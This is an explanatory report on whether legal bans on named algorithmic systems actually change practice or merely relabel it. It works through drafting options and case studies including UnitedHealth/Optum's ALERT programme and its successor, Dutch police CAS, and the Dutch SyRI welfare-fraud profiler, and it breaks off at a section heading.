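# Do bans on named algorithmic systems change practice or only relabel it?

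## What it means to ban an algorithmic system by name

Governments and companies use software to score, rank and select people, for example to choose which benefit claimants to investigate, set a patient's hours of home care, or match a face to a photograph of a suspect. This report calls all such software an automated system, whether or not it uses machine learning, so a points table in a spreadsheet counts. A named ban is a legal act that halts one identified system, product, programme or model. Courts, legislatures and regulators have imposed a number of these bans. The US Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining programme, in 2003, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled against SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud profiler.

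Most algorithmic systems that end do so without a ban. Research summarised in Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) covered 61 cancelled public projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular algorithms in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). Organisations had dropped 24 of the systems, mostly by their own choice. When a court or agency forced them to stop, the process took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid (the US public health insurance for people with low incomes) worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement. The researchers chose cases partly because they were well documented in the public record, so these proportions are not rates for algorithms in general.

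People usually care less about the software than about the practice, which is what an organisation does to people with it: which data it uses, whom it selects, by what rule and with what consequences. A ban on the software may or may not change the practice.

### The layers under one name

Johnson and colleagues treat an algorithm as an "assemblage", a technical object together with the social relationships that keep it going. When drafting or judging a ban, it helps to separate five layers: the code or model that turns inputs into a score; the data feeds that supply the inputs; the office whose staff run the system and act on its output; the decision the score serves, such as whether to stop a payment; and the brand, which is often the only layer the public has heard of.

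In an invented example, a city's housing-benefit office licenses a program called Lantern from a company called Brackwater. Each month Lantern takes in water-meter readings, address records and bank balances, gives every claimant a score from 0 to 100, and lists everyone above 70. A fraud team of four suspends payment to the people on the list until they prove they are entitled to it. After some bad press, the council votes that "the city shall not use Lantern".

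The office lets the licence lapse. The water company keeps sending readings under a separate contract. The fraud team still has its savings target, and one member remembers roughly which factors counted. She puts them in a spreadsheet and lists everyone who scores above 70. The council has removed the brand and Brackwater's code but kept the feeds, the team and the suspension rule. A tenant whose water use fell because he spent a month in hospital loses his rent money, as he would have before. This is relabelling, which means continuing substantially the same practice under a new name, office or product.

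If the council had instead ended the supply of water and bank data, Lantern could have kept its name and stayed on the office's computers, but its list would have been quite different. If the council had required the team to keep paying people until an investigation finished, the list would have been the same, but the tenant would have had an interview instead of losing his rent money.

*AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed systems leave behind, gives reasons to expect something like the spreadsheet. Staff can carry on a system's categories, thresholds and habits of decision as informal "best practices", and people who want to avoid blame have a motive to keep using its justifications. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on mechanisms than on observed cases. The paper acknowledges that any lasting effect of Amazon's recruiting tool on the company's hiring is an inference.

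There is better evidence that a product can survive a change of brand. PredPol sold software that forecast where crime would happen. Johnson and colleagues recount that the company renamed itself Geolitica one month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. In 2023 another police-technology firm, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the software. A city that had written "PredPol" into its rules would have faced an argument over whether those rules covered the later products.

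Political scientists who study how governments end things make a related distinction between ending a governmental function and ending an organisation. The council could abolish its fraud team and hand the same work to the finance department. *Public policy termination*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, treats the two kinds of ending separately and examines why termination is so rarely observed.

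### Whom each legal act binds

An injunction is a court order requiring a party to do something or stop doing it. In US federal courts, it binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone acting in concert with them, provided that they have actual notice of it. This list comes from the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders*, which closely tracks the general federal rule. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), reproduced by OpenJurist, the Supreme Court said that a court may not write an injunction so broadly that it punishes people who act independently and whose rights have not been adjudicated. An injunction against the city would therefore probably bind a contractor that ran Lantern on the city's behalf, but it would not bind the next county, which has its own licence.

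An injunction binds a party more than a place, and how long it lasts depends on its type. A restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to more time. A preliminary injunction normally lasts as long as the case, and a permanent one lasts until a court changes or lifts it. The U.S. Court of International Trade rule also requires a judge to describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail, so claimants could ask for an order against suspending payments based on a score, which would also cover the spreadsheet.

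A declaration is weaker in form because it settles a legal question and need not order anyone to do anything. In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court held that one section of a statute and one chapter of a decree had no binding effect for the claimants and those they represented. It left a general data-sharing section in force and refused to order the destruction of data. A declaration does not expire, but a legislature can respond with re-authorisation, a new law or policy that supplies the legal basis the halted system lacked.

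A budget prohibition binds the agencies that spend the funds in question, wherever they operate, but leaves existing code and data in place. Its weak point is duration, because everything in an annual appropriation act is presumed to last one fiscal year, according to *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the spending-law manual kept by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress can overcome the presumption with "words of futurity", most often "hereafter", though in 2002 a federal appeals court declined to give even that word permanent effect because doing so would have repealed another provision of the same act. A limit on money in "this Act" leaves an agency free to use money from a different act. The wording "this or any other Act" covers that money too, but only for the same fiscal year. Adding "with respect to any fiscal year" makes the limit permanent, as GAO concluded about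 a restriction on disclosing firearms-trace data.

Naming a target in a law also carries a constitutional risk. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down an appropriation provision that barred salaries for certain named individuals, ruling that it was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The case involved people rather than products, but a drafter who plans to name a company should know about it.

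Regulators can also issue bans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers*) lets a national data-protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The order can apply to a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or to a processor, which handles the data for the controller. Each authority acts within its own member state, with a lead authority for processing that crosses borders, and the affected party can go to court. The ban applies to the processing of personal data, so an authority could prohibit the monthly matching of water readings to claimants without naming Lantern. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission barred the retailer Rite Aid, but not its competitors, from using facial recognition for five years, an example that Johnson and colleagues include.

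A settlement binds the parties that sign it, on terms they agree to, and carries the authority of a court once a judge enters it as a consent order. Clearview AI built a database of more than three billion faceprints from images online, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it under an Illinois privacy law. The consent order of May 2022 permanently bars Clearview from offering the database to most businesses and other private entities nationwide. For five years, it also bars the company from selling access to any entity in Illinois, including the police. Clearview could still sell to police forces in other states because the nationwide ban covers private customers.

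A city ordinance binds only those the city defines as covered. The City and County of San Francisco (2019) made it unlawful for city departments to obtain, retain, access or use face recognition on city-issued software or devices, or to use information obtained from it. The ban does not cover shops, landlords or federal agencies. The District Attorney and the Sheriff do not count as departments when they investigate or prosecute, if they certify in writing that they need a specific technology and either explain how the rules would obstruct that work or declare that the explanation itself would obstruct it. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and port are also exempt from the face-recognition clause. The ban has no end date, but the city's legislators and voters had amended the section that contains it three times by January 2025.

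### Seven units for writing a prohibition

The type of legal act leaves open how the text describes the thing it forbids. The sample clauses below all address the Lantern problem.

| Unit | Sample clause | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "The city shall not use Lantern." | The spreadsheet, or Lantern under a new brand |
| Supplier | "The city shall not buy or license software from Brackwater." | A rival's copy, or a tool the city builds itself |
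| Technique | "The city shall not use machine learning in benefit administration." | A hand-written points table that yields the same list |
| Function | "The city shall not use software of any design to select benefit claimants for fraud checks." | Staff who apply the same criteria by hand |
| Capability class | "The city shall not use software able to link one person's records across three or more databases." | A tool that needs only two |
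| Outcome | "The office shall wrongly suspend no more than 1 in 1,000 claimants a year, whatever tool it uses." | Any harm that the office does not measure |
| Developer | "Brackwater shall not develop or sell software that scores benefit claimants." | Other developers |

A function-based rule covers any system used for a stated purpose, whatever its name or design. A capability-class rule covers any system that can do a stated task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task, and may use a measured threshold to identify the ability. An outcome requirement is a duty to keep a measured result within limits. Drafters can also extend a ban on a named system with a successor clause, such as "or any later version or replacement of Lantern", though people will disagree about what counts as a replacement.

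Actual bans mix techniques and functions. San Francisco's ban appears to target a technique but defines it by function, covering any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from the face, whatever the method.

A supplier clause and a developer clause can name the same company, but the first restricts the buyer and the second restricts the maker. Developer clauses seem to be less common. Every policy that Johnson and colleagues found for their cases restricted the use of a technology, and none restricted its development. They also report that when courts ruled against an algorithm that had cut home-care hours in Arkansas, the state paid the whole $460,000 settlement, and interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, paid none of it. A vendor in that position can keep selling to other states.

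A ban on a named system is easier to enforce than a broader ban and less likely to catch harmless software by mistake, which is presumably why drafters keep using names. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether Lantern is running. To enforce the function clause, the inspector has to work out why the fraud team opened each file. The capability clause could well cover the city's payroll system.

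### What to ask after a halt

Bans differ in instrument and wording, but the test for each is whether the practice stopped, shrank, improved, moved or carried on after the halt.

In the Lantern case, the practice stops if nobody suspends benefits based on a suspicion score any more. It shrinks if the team does the same thing to fewer people or with less data. It improves if selection continues but, for example, there are fewer wrongful suspensions or payments continue during the check. It moves, or is displaced, if the county or a contractor outside the ban takes over the work. It continues if the spreadsheet does what Lantern did, or if a new law brings Lantern back. More than one of these can be true at once, for example if a city stops scoring tenants while the county starts.

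The answer can also differ between new cases and old ones. Johnson and colleagues studied deployed systems that were later abandoned, and in most cases the owners did not revisit earlier decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at CVs that an algorithm had rejected. After protests in 2020, however, UK exam boards withdrew every grade that an algorithm had set and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. The Idaho home care settlement similarly guaranteed the original budgets of people whose budgets the algorithm had cut.

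Often nobody knows whether a ban changed practice or only relabelled it. *AI Debris* describes reporting that covers bias incidents in detail but includes almost nothing about what the organisation did afterwards. A missing record of the old practice is therefore weak evidence that it ended.

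## How to tell a changed practice from a new label

To find out whether a ban changed a practice, someone has to describe the practice before and after the ban, covering the same points each time. The earlier description is usually harder to get. An agency that has switched off a system has little reason to keep the manuals, so an investigator who arrives two years later may have nothing to compare the new programme with. The drafter of a ban can address this with little effort by requiring the system's owner to file a description of the practice when the ban takes effect.

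### What to record and how to classify it

Seven features describe most practices: the input data, the rule that selects people, the share of people it flags, the staff who act on a flag, the scripts they follow, the consequence for the person, and how that person can appeal.

Staff and scripts mainly show where a new programme came from. The rule, the share of people flagged and the consequence are better evidence of what happens to people, because an old team can switch to something harmless and a new team can apply the old rule unchanged. When the evidence conflicts, it helps to take some people whom the old system flagged and check whether the new arrangement would flag them too, and what would happen to them next.

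The comparison should then fit at least one of six categories.

| Outcome | What the second record shows |
| --- | --- |
| Ended | Nobody selects people for this consequence any more, with software or by hand |
| Replaced by human judgement | Staff still select people, but case by case, without the score or its thresholds |
| Rebuilt with safeguards | Software still selects people, but they have a protection they lacked before |
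| Re-authorised | The practice goes on, and a new law or policy supplies the missing legal basis |
| Displaced | The practice stopped where the ban applies and started or grew where it does not |
| Relabelled | The data, rule and consequence are much the same under a new name, office or product |

If the fraud officer in the Lantern example had thrown away the old factors and cut-off and read each file, the case would count as human judgement instead of relabelling. The two can be hard to tell apart, since people who have worked with a score for years may apply its thresholds from memory. If the reviewers pick out nearly the same tenants as the score did, at nearly the same rate, practice has probably changed less than it appears.

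A practice can also shrink without changing category, so the share flagged belongs next to the label.

### How ALERT worked

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, manages its mental-health coverage through its subsidiary Optum. Optum used a set of algorithms called ALERT (Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment) to find people who were having a lot of therapy. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reconstructed the history of ALERT from internal documents, court records and interviews. Ed Jones, who co-developed the algorithms at a company that later merged with United, said they were originally meant to save lives by identifying patients at risk of suicide or substance use.

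In 2008 Congress passed a parity law that stops most health plans from limiting mental-health care more strictly than physical care. Insurers could no longer put special caps on therapy sessions, but they could still refuse to pay for care they judged medically unnecessary. United redeployed ALERT to look for overuse.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint for ERISA Violations* (2021), filed under the federal law on employee benefits, describes how ALERT worked. It had more than 50 algorithms. Nine could lead to a denial, and four used only visit frequency. The "high utilization" algorithms were triggered after 21 visits in six months. A care advocate, a licensed clinician working for the company, then called the therapist. If the advocate thought the treatment fell outside the company's guidelines and the therapist would not agree to change it, the case went to a peer reviewer with a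 doctorate, who could end coverage.

According to court filings that ProPublica cites, the company pushed advocates to get the treatment changed or refer the therapist to peer review in 20% of their cases. At one point they were referring 40%. A peer review usually took less than 12 minutes. The regulators counted more than 34,000 therapy sessions, worth $8 million, that United had refused to pay for in New York between 2013 and 2020.

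United applied this kind of check to all psychotherapy but to only a few physical treatments, such as physical therapy and chiropractic. That difference was the alleged violation of the parity law. The law did not forbid the algorithms themselves, so in principle the company could have complied by checking physical care just as strictly.

### How far the enforcement reached

California acted first, with a report by its Department of Managed Health Care, *Focused Survey of Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act Implementation* (2018). ProPublica reports that the department found ALERT in breach of the parity law, but that the corrective plan applied only to market plans in California. In *Ryan S. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2024), a federal appeals court cited a California agency's finding that United companies reviewed mental-health claims more stringently. It held that a patient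 who alleged a stricter internal review process had stated a valid claim under the parity law.

In Massachusetts, the insurer Harvard Pilgrim and its contractor Optum settled with the state Attorney General's Office in February 2020 through an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that takes the place of a lawsuit. According to ProPublica, the agreement restricted ALERT for one of the state's largest health plans. CommonWealth Beacon, a local news outlet, reported that Harvard Pilgrim and two other insurers, Fallon and AllWays, were accused of breaking the parity law. ProPublica's summary that three states "deemed" the programme illegal is a little loose, because California's regulator made a finding but the other two actions ended in settlements.

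The New York Attorney General and the US Department of Labor jointly sued UnitedHealthcare in August 2021 and settled the same day. The company denied New York's allegations, according to its notice to members, *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information*. The law firm Manatt's *Mental Health Parity Update* puts the payments over ALERT at $3.6 million for patients and about $1 million in penalties. The larger figure in the U.S. Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M* includes a separate claim about lower payments to psychologists and counsellors.

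The settlement named ALERT and limited its effects. United agreed to stop issuing denials resulting from ALERT to members of self-funded employer plans, where the employer pays the claims itself, and to eligible members of insured plans in New York. For the New York members, it also agreed not to use ALERT to contact therapists or patients in order to limit care.

Manatt notes that the settlement neither prohibited nor condoned "a different concurrent review program" that might also end in denials. For the New York group, United could not start any such programme before January 2023 and had to describe it to the Attorney General, who could object. An inspector who checked those plans in 2022 would have found the practice gone, but perhaps only temporarily.

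The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and the Department of Labor gave ProPublica written answers about the limits of their powers (CMS and DOL, 2024). The Labor Department had obtained relief for self-insured plans nationwide and had worked with New York on insured plans there, but it has no authority over Medicaid. It also confirmed that United may run other review programmes that deny care if they comply with the benefits law.

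Within two weeks of the settlement, the Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group, warned about this fragmentation in *A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare’s Recent Parity Settlements* (2021). It noted that a company often uses much the same policies across many plans, while a different regulator oversees each type of plan.

### What ProPublica found three years later

By 2024 Optum was running a programme called Outpatient Care Engagement. Here is how the records from the Labor Department and ProPublica compare.

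| Point | ALERT | Outpatient Care Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Claims and clinical data | Claims and clinical data |
| Selection rule | More than 20 sessions in six months, or two a week for six weeks, among other triggers | More than 30 sessions in eight months, or two a week for six weeks |
| Share flagged | Up to 15% of patients in outpatient care | Up to 10% of cases |
| Staff | Care advocates and peer reviewers | More than 50 care advocates, peer reviewers, ALERT's former director in charge |
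| Script and contact | Scripted calls to therapists | Nearly the same script, from the same phone number |
| Consequence | Coverage could end | Coverage can end after a "medical necessity" review; the company says it cannot after a "consultation" |
| Chance to object | A call with a peer reviewer | A call with a peer reviewer, or declining a consultation |

The new session threshold is slightly looser. A patient who sees a therapist every week would have triggered the old rule in week 21 and would trigger the new one in week 31. A patient who misses every sixth week would have triggered only the old rule. The frequency trigger is the same for people in therapy twice a week, who are often the most seriously ill.

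The fall from 15% to 10% is harder to interpret. Both figures are upper limits, one counts patients and the other counts cases, and the two programmes may cover different mixes of people. The share flagged could have fallen by a third or not at all.

The script, the phone number and the director show convincingly that the new programme descends from the old one. Whether patients face the same treatment depends more on the consequence, and Optum runs two kinds of review. The first is consultations, which company records show in about 20 state Medicaid programmes. The new thresholds in the table come from these consultations. The second is medical-necessity review of routine therapy, which applies in about 18 states and Washington, D.C., to people with both Medicaid and Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65.

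Optum's spokesperson, Christine Hauser, said that the company had discontinued ALERT, that its new programme was separate, and that all its reviews complied with the law. She added that one category of review was voluntary and did not lead to denials. Tennessee's Medicaid agency agreed that it was voluntary, telling ProPublica that therapists could refuse the conversations without adverse consequences.

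Hauser's reply addresses the consequence of the consultations and matters a good deal there, but nothing ProPublica quotes from it disputes the thresholds, the script, the phone number or the director's role. She also did not explain why a recent company manual for Louisiana still described ALERT itself as operating. Her statement that the reviews are lawful does not establish whether the practice changed, because the 2021 settlement did not rule out a lawful successor. The statement also reveals little about patients with both Medicare and Medicaid, because CMS and DOL confirm that the federal parity laws do not apply to their plans.

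Therapists' accounts suggest that the calls can still be coercive. Jordan Bracht, a therapist in Oklahoma, had two patients with both kinds of insurance who needed sessions twice a week. A care advocate left her a message saying the case would go to peer review if she did not respond within a week. In Virginia, Chanelle Henderson got a similar message in 2022 about a Medicaid patient. The inquiry grew into an audit of her whole practice and a demand for about $20,000, which United later halved. Two practices cannot show how often a review ends in a denial, and ProPublica does not give the most useful figure, the new programme's denial rate.

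On this evidence, the outcome differs by type of plan:

- **Self-funded employer plans.** Denials through ALERT appear to have ended. The evidence is mainly the company's own assurance to the Labor Department.
- **Insured plans in New York.** The practice stopped at least until 2023. ProPublica reports that the new programme targets plans outside the earlier sanctions, which suggests that it stayed stopped.
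- **Patients with both Medicare and Medicaid.** The practice looks relabelled, since a flag can still lead through the same steps to a loss of coverage.
- **Medicaid consultations.** The selection is relabelled and the consequence is milder, if therapists really can decline. "Rebuilt with safeguards" would also be a fair description.
- **Louisiana Medicaid.** If the manual is accurate, ALERT never stopped and did not even change its name.

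Displacement is harder to establish. Lauren Finke of The Kennedy Forum told ProPublica that insurers can "just move their scrutinized practices to other products in different locations". But Washington State's Medicaid agency said that ALERT had ended there three years earlier, which implies that ALERT was already reviewing Medicaid patients before the settlement. Where that was so, the practice did not move, and the enforcement did not cover it. New York's Medicaid programme is a more likely case of displacement, because company records add it to the list only in the last quarter of 2024. Confirming this would still require checking whether ALERT had covered the same patients before 2021.

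### Whether the ban caused the change

A before-and-after comparison can show that a practice changed without showing that the ban caused the change. In ALERT's case, even the date of the change is disputed. In 2021, The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, quoted United as saying it was settling over "business practices no longer used by the company". Joe Parks, medical director of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing, said that United had stopped using ALERT long before the settlement and had adopted outside clinical criteria. If Parks was right, the settlement did not end United's use of ALERT.

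Other evidence conflicts with this. The government said in a joint press release, quoted by The Kennedy Forum, that United had denied claims under ALERT even during the COVID-19 pandemic. ProPublica interviewed seven former employees who had worked with the system between 2006 and 2021. Perhaps United phased ALERT out gradually during the investigation, which had been under way since about 2016. In that case, the investigation deserves more credit than the final document.

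A fall in therapy denials in 2021 could have come from the ALERT case, from a separate class action called *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, or from both. In February 2021, the court in *Wit* ordered the company to reprocess 67,000 claims because of the guidelines it had used to judge them. Manatt notes that *Wit* was on appeal when the ALERT settlement came out.

The best test is to look at places the ban did not reach. United faced a restriction on ALERT in New York's insured plans but none in Louisiana's Medicaid plan. Three years later, a manual still described ALERT in Louisiana, while ProPublica reported that the successor was used mostly in plans outside the earlier sanctions. This pattern suggests that the settlement changed practice where it applied, because it is hard to explain if United had simply lost interest in reviewing therapy. The comparison is rough because Medicaid pays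 insurers differently from employer plans, often with a fixed sum per person that rewards spending less on care.

### What two surveys recorded

A single case cannot show how often each outcome occurs. Two surveys of abandoned systems come closest to a wider view, but both are mainly about why organisations stop using algorithms rather than what happens afterwards.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study supported by Carnegie UK, covers 61 public projects. The team, from the Data Justice Lab, asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news and government websites during 2020. It then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. Concerns inside government about whether the system worked played a part in 31 of the 61 decisions, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. A decision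 could have several causes.

Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into regular use. Eighteen cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition, and the remaining 12 projects stopped during development or after a trial. Roughly half the sample therefore had little or no established practice to compare with what came later. Redden and colleagues add that some police forces in the pre-emptive group may have tried the technology through outside suppliers without anyone knowing.

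The short entry for each project explains what the system did and why it stopped. It mentions a successor only now and then, but the scattered remarks show how varied the outcomes were:

- Houston's school district dropped software that rated teachers and did not replace it with other software.
- Spokane, in Washington State, gave up one tool for assessing defendants before trial and adopted a simpler one.
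- Michigan stopped using software to decide who had committed unemployment fraud, and a 2017 state law required people to do the job.
- Los Angeles County rejected a model that scored children's risk of harm, with 95% false positives in testing, but the same official report recommended that the department keep exploring predictive analytics.

Johnson and colleagues took their 40 cases from published research, three databases of AI incidents, expert advice and web searches, and built a timeline for each from public documents. They divide abandonment into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Only the last phase concerns what happens after the decision. It covers whether owners reversed earlier decisions, whether they compensated anyone, and whether the product reappeared elsewhere, which the researchers call "reincarnation". They give examples of each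 but do not say how many of the 24 abandoned systems had a successor.

Johnson and colleagues' counting rule also limits what the number 24 can show. They count a system as abandoned once any one of the organisations using it drops it. PredPol, the crime-forecasting software, therefore counts as abandoned although dozens of other US cities had contracts for it. Both surveys list SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud profiler, as stopped, but neither classification shows how Dutch fraud checks worked afterwards.

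Neither survey can supply a rate of relabelling. The examples do establish that real endings, human replacements and changes of product all occur.

### A system that ended without a ban

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) stopped without a court case or a prohibition. The entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, describes how it worked. CAS divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted recent crimes of a given type in or around the square, and known suspects living nearby, over a 12-week period. A statistical model turned the counts into a probability that such a crime would happen there soon, and CAS put the high-risk squares and times on a map. Staff combined the map with other police information to recommend where officers should go.

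The police had used CAS since 2015 and phased it out from 1 December 2025 after an internal evaluation. The justice minister, David van Weel, explained the decision in March 2026 in a written answer to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). He said that CAS had helped some teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. The police had started checking all their riskier algorithms against stricter internal standards. CAS did not meet them, and fixing it was not worth the effort.

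Outside pressure may still have contributed to the decision. Amnesty International had warned that CAS could reinforce existing prejudices, and van Weel said the police had changed the algorithm several times, partly in response to such concerns. But nobody had banned CAS by name, and a quality check that applied to many systems was enough to end it.

Classifying this case requires knowing both the old practice and the new one. The public register describes the old data, the old rule and the role of staff, but Van Weel did not say how teams now decide where to patrol. The most likely category is "replaced by human judgement", because officers were already using other sources alongside the map. Confirming this would require comparing patrol records from before and after December 2025 to see whether officers still went to the same squares.

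### Why investigators find more relabelling than endings

The newspaper NRC reported the end of CAS almost three months later, under the headline that police had dropped it "in stilte" (quietly). The delay was longer in Los Angeles, where, according to Redden and colleagues, the police suspended LASER, a crime prediction programme, in August 2018 and the public did not find out until the following spring. Without a public register or a persistent journalist, the public presumably never learns that some systems have ended.

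A relabelled programme is easier to notice than the end of a practice. It has manuals, staff and savings targets, and its staff keep calling people who remember the previous programme. Therapists contacted by Optum, for example, could give ProPublica names, dates and voicemails. When a practice ends, the people it would have targeted next usually don't know that they avoided it.

Relabelling is also easier to prove than a real ending. A reporter can make a good case for relabelling from one matching manual and one phone number, but to prove that a practice ended, the reporter would have to rule out a successor in every office, contractor and neighbouring jurisdiction. An insurer reviving a banned programme also makes a better news story than an insurer complying with a settlement. And the old practice is best documented where there was a long legal fight, so the cases that can be compared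 tend to involve owners who wanted to keep their systems.

Published cases can understate how often bans work. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 bans end the practice in 80 cases and only relabel it in 20. If investigators document one in ten of the endings and three in five of the relabellings, the published record will contain 8 endings and 12 relabellings. A reader would conclude that most bans fail, although four in five had worked.

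Some bias runs the other way, since a company that changes the phone number, the script and the manager along with the name may never get caught. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so a lack of reported relabeling doesn't prove that practice changed. A fairer estimate would start from a list of halted systems, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and track what happened after each one stopped. The Dutch register makes that possible on a small scale because it keeps entries for algorithms that are out of use, with their end dates. It would be more useful if each entry also had to include what replaced the system.

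## Tracing a banned system through Dutch welfare-fraud checks

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), appears in both surveys of stopped algorithms. A court disabled the software, but the neighbourhood fraud checks it served had started before it existed and continued after the court stopped it. Most of those checks never used SyRI.

### A practice older than its software

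In 2003 a group of Dutch public bodies agreed to investigate benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment together. They set up the National Steering Group for Intervention Teams (LSI in its Dutch initials), chaired by the social affairs ministry. According to The Hague District Court, its members came to include the tax authority, the Labour Inspectorate, the immigration service, the municipalities and two benefit agencies, the UWV (employee insurance such as unemployment benefit) and the SVB (state pensions and child benefit).

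The agencies soon began linking their records. In 2005 a project called Waterproof used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Very low use can mean that nobody lives at an address, and very high use can mean that an undeclared person lives there. After the data-protection authority criticised the project, government investigators built a closed environment called the "black box", where they linked files and developed risk profiles until 2010. Parliament gave this kind of linking its own legal basis from January 2014, under the name SyRI.

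Only 22 of the 160 projects that the LSI oversaw between 2008 and 2014 used SyRI or its precursors. After the detailed rules took effect, the government launched five more SyRI projects, including two in Rotterdam, one in Haarlem and one called GALOP II. A ban on SyRI could therefore apply to only a small part of the intervention teams' work.

### How SyRI produced a risk report

The judgment describes the procedure in detail:

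1. Two or more agencies asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a particular project. The LSI advised the minister on the request.
2. The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, debts and benefits.
3. The foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the linked files through a risk model. Each indicator carried points, and a less probable circumstance scored higher. A total above a fixed cut-off counted as a potential hit.
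4. The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to an analysis unit at the Labour Inspectorate. Staff there removed false positives and decided who was worth investigating.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people or companies to the agencies that had asked for the project. The police and prosecutors could also request it.

A risk report could stay in a register for two years. It could not be the sole basis for a penalty, and the agencies did not have to act on it. But nobody had to tell the person concerned about it. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and residents could ask whether they were in the register. Those who did not ask might find out only when an investigation began.

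The government kept the indicators secret because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. It disclosed a few, such as a bank balance that grew exponentially in a year, or someone who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered multiple vehicles in a short time. It described the model as a "simple decision tree".

### What the judgment disabled and what it left

A coalition of human-rights lawyers, privacy groups and therapists sued the state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined the case on the coalition's side. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion.

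In its ruling of 5 February 2020, the court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud was a serious problem, citing an uncontested figure of €153 million in social-security fraud, and said that the state should use new technology against it. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the law allowed both. It declined to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data-protection law.

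SyRI failed the court's balancing test for two groups of reasons, the first of which concerned transparency. Without the model's indicators or details of its validation, the court could not check how SyRI worked, and people named in risk reports could hardly contest them. Secrecy also made any discrimination harder to detect. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make biased links based on low income or migration background, but did not find that it had discriminated.

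The second group concerned limits on data. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the 17 categories excluded. Each agency judged for itself whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the full combination of files beforehand. The LSI could not fill that role because its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The state had also carried out one privacy assessment for the legislation as a whole instead of one for each project.

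The order was much narrower than the claim. It ended the binding effect of Section 65 of the Work and Income (Implementation Organisation Structure) Act, usually called the SUWI Act, and of Chapter 5a of the decree under it. Section 65 let the minister process data in SyRI, and Chapter 5a set out the details.

Section 64 lets the listed agencies form partnerships against fraud and obliges the partners to give each other the data they need for that purpose. The court held that this section, viewed separately, did not breach Article 8, so it stayed in force. The LSI could therefore still exchange data, although it had lost its shared risk model. The court also refused to make the state publish the risk models, pointing the claimants to a different type of court procedure, and rejected the request to destroy all the data as too general.

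### The replacement that the ministry dropped

The state did not appeal. Berkhout, ten Hoor and colleagues (2023) write in *Onderweg naar een toekomstbestendige LSI*, an evaluation of the LSI by the consultancy Berenschot, that this was mainly because SyRI had not proved effective in practice. The ministry first planned a successor that would be more effective, more transparent and better for privacy. In April 2022 the minister told parliament that no new risk model was needed, because nobody had shown convincingly that such a tool would work.

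The shared model ended, and the government abandoned its plan for an official replacement. The judgment contributed to this, but the government did not value the tool highly. SyRI is therefore a weak test of whether a ban works when the owner badly wants to keep the system.

The neighbourhood projects went on. Berkhout and colleagues count 93 area-based projects from 2003 to 2017 and 57 from 2018 until their evaluation, which works out at roughly six a year and then eleven. The later period includes two years before the judgment, so the increase was not simply a response to it. The association of municipalities had also been looking for places to run projects, with 27 a year as a guideline. (The evaluation's total for 2003 to 2017, including projects on particular industries, is 161. The court's figure of 160 for seven of those years must rest on a different way of counting.)

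A typical area project now starts when a municipality chooses a neighbourhood. Each agency then uses its own criteria to search its records for addresses there that might involve a breach of the rules. It uploads each address, along with the suspicion, to a secure system run by the Labour Inspectorate. Only the project's leaders can see all the uploads. They pick out the addresses that two or more agencies submitted, plus any others they think will interest more than one. Officials from the agencies discuss these at a "case table" and decide what to do, which can mean a desk check, an invitation to talk, observation from the street or a home visit.

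Berkhout and colleagues conclude from this that no far-reaching data exchange or algorithmic analysis takes place before the case table. This fairly describes the matching step, which a spreadsheet could do, but it leaves out how each agency compiles its own list.

### The case for calling it SyRI

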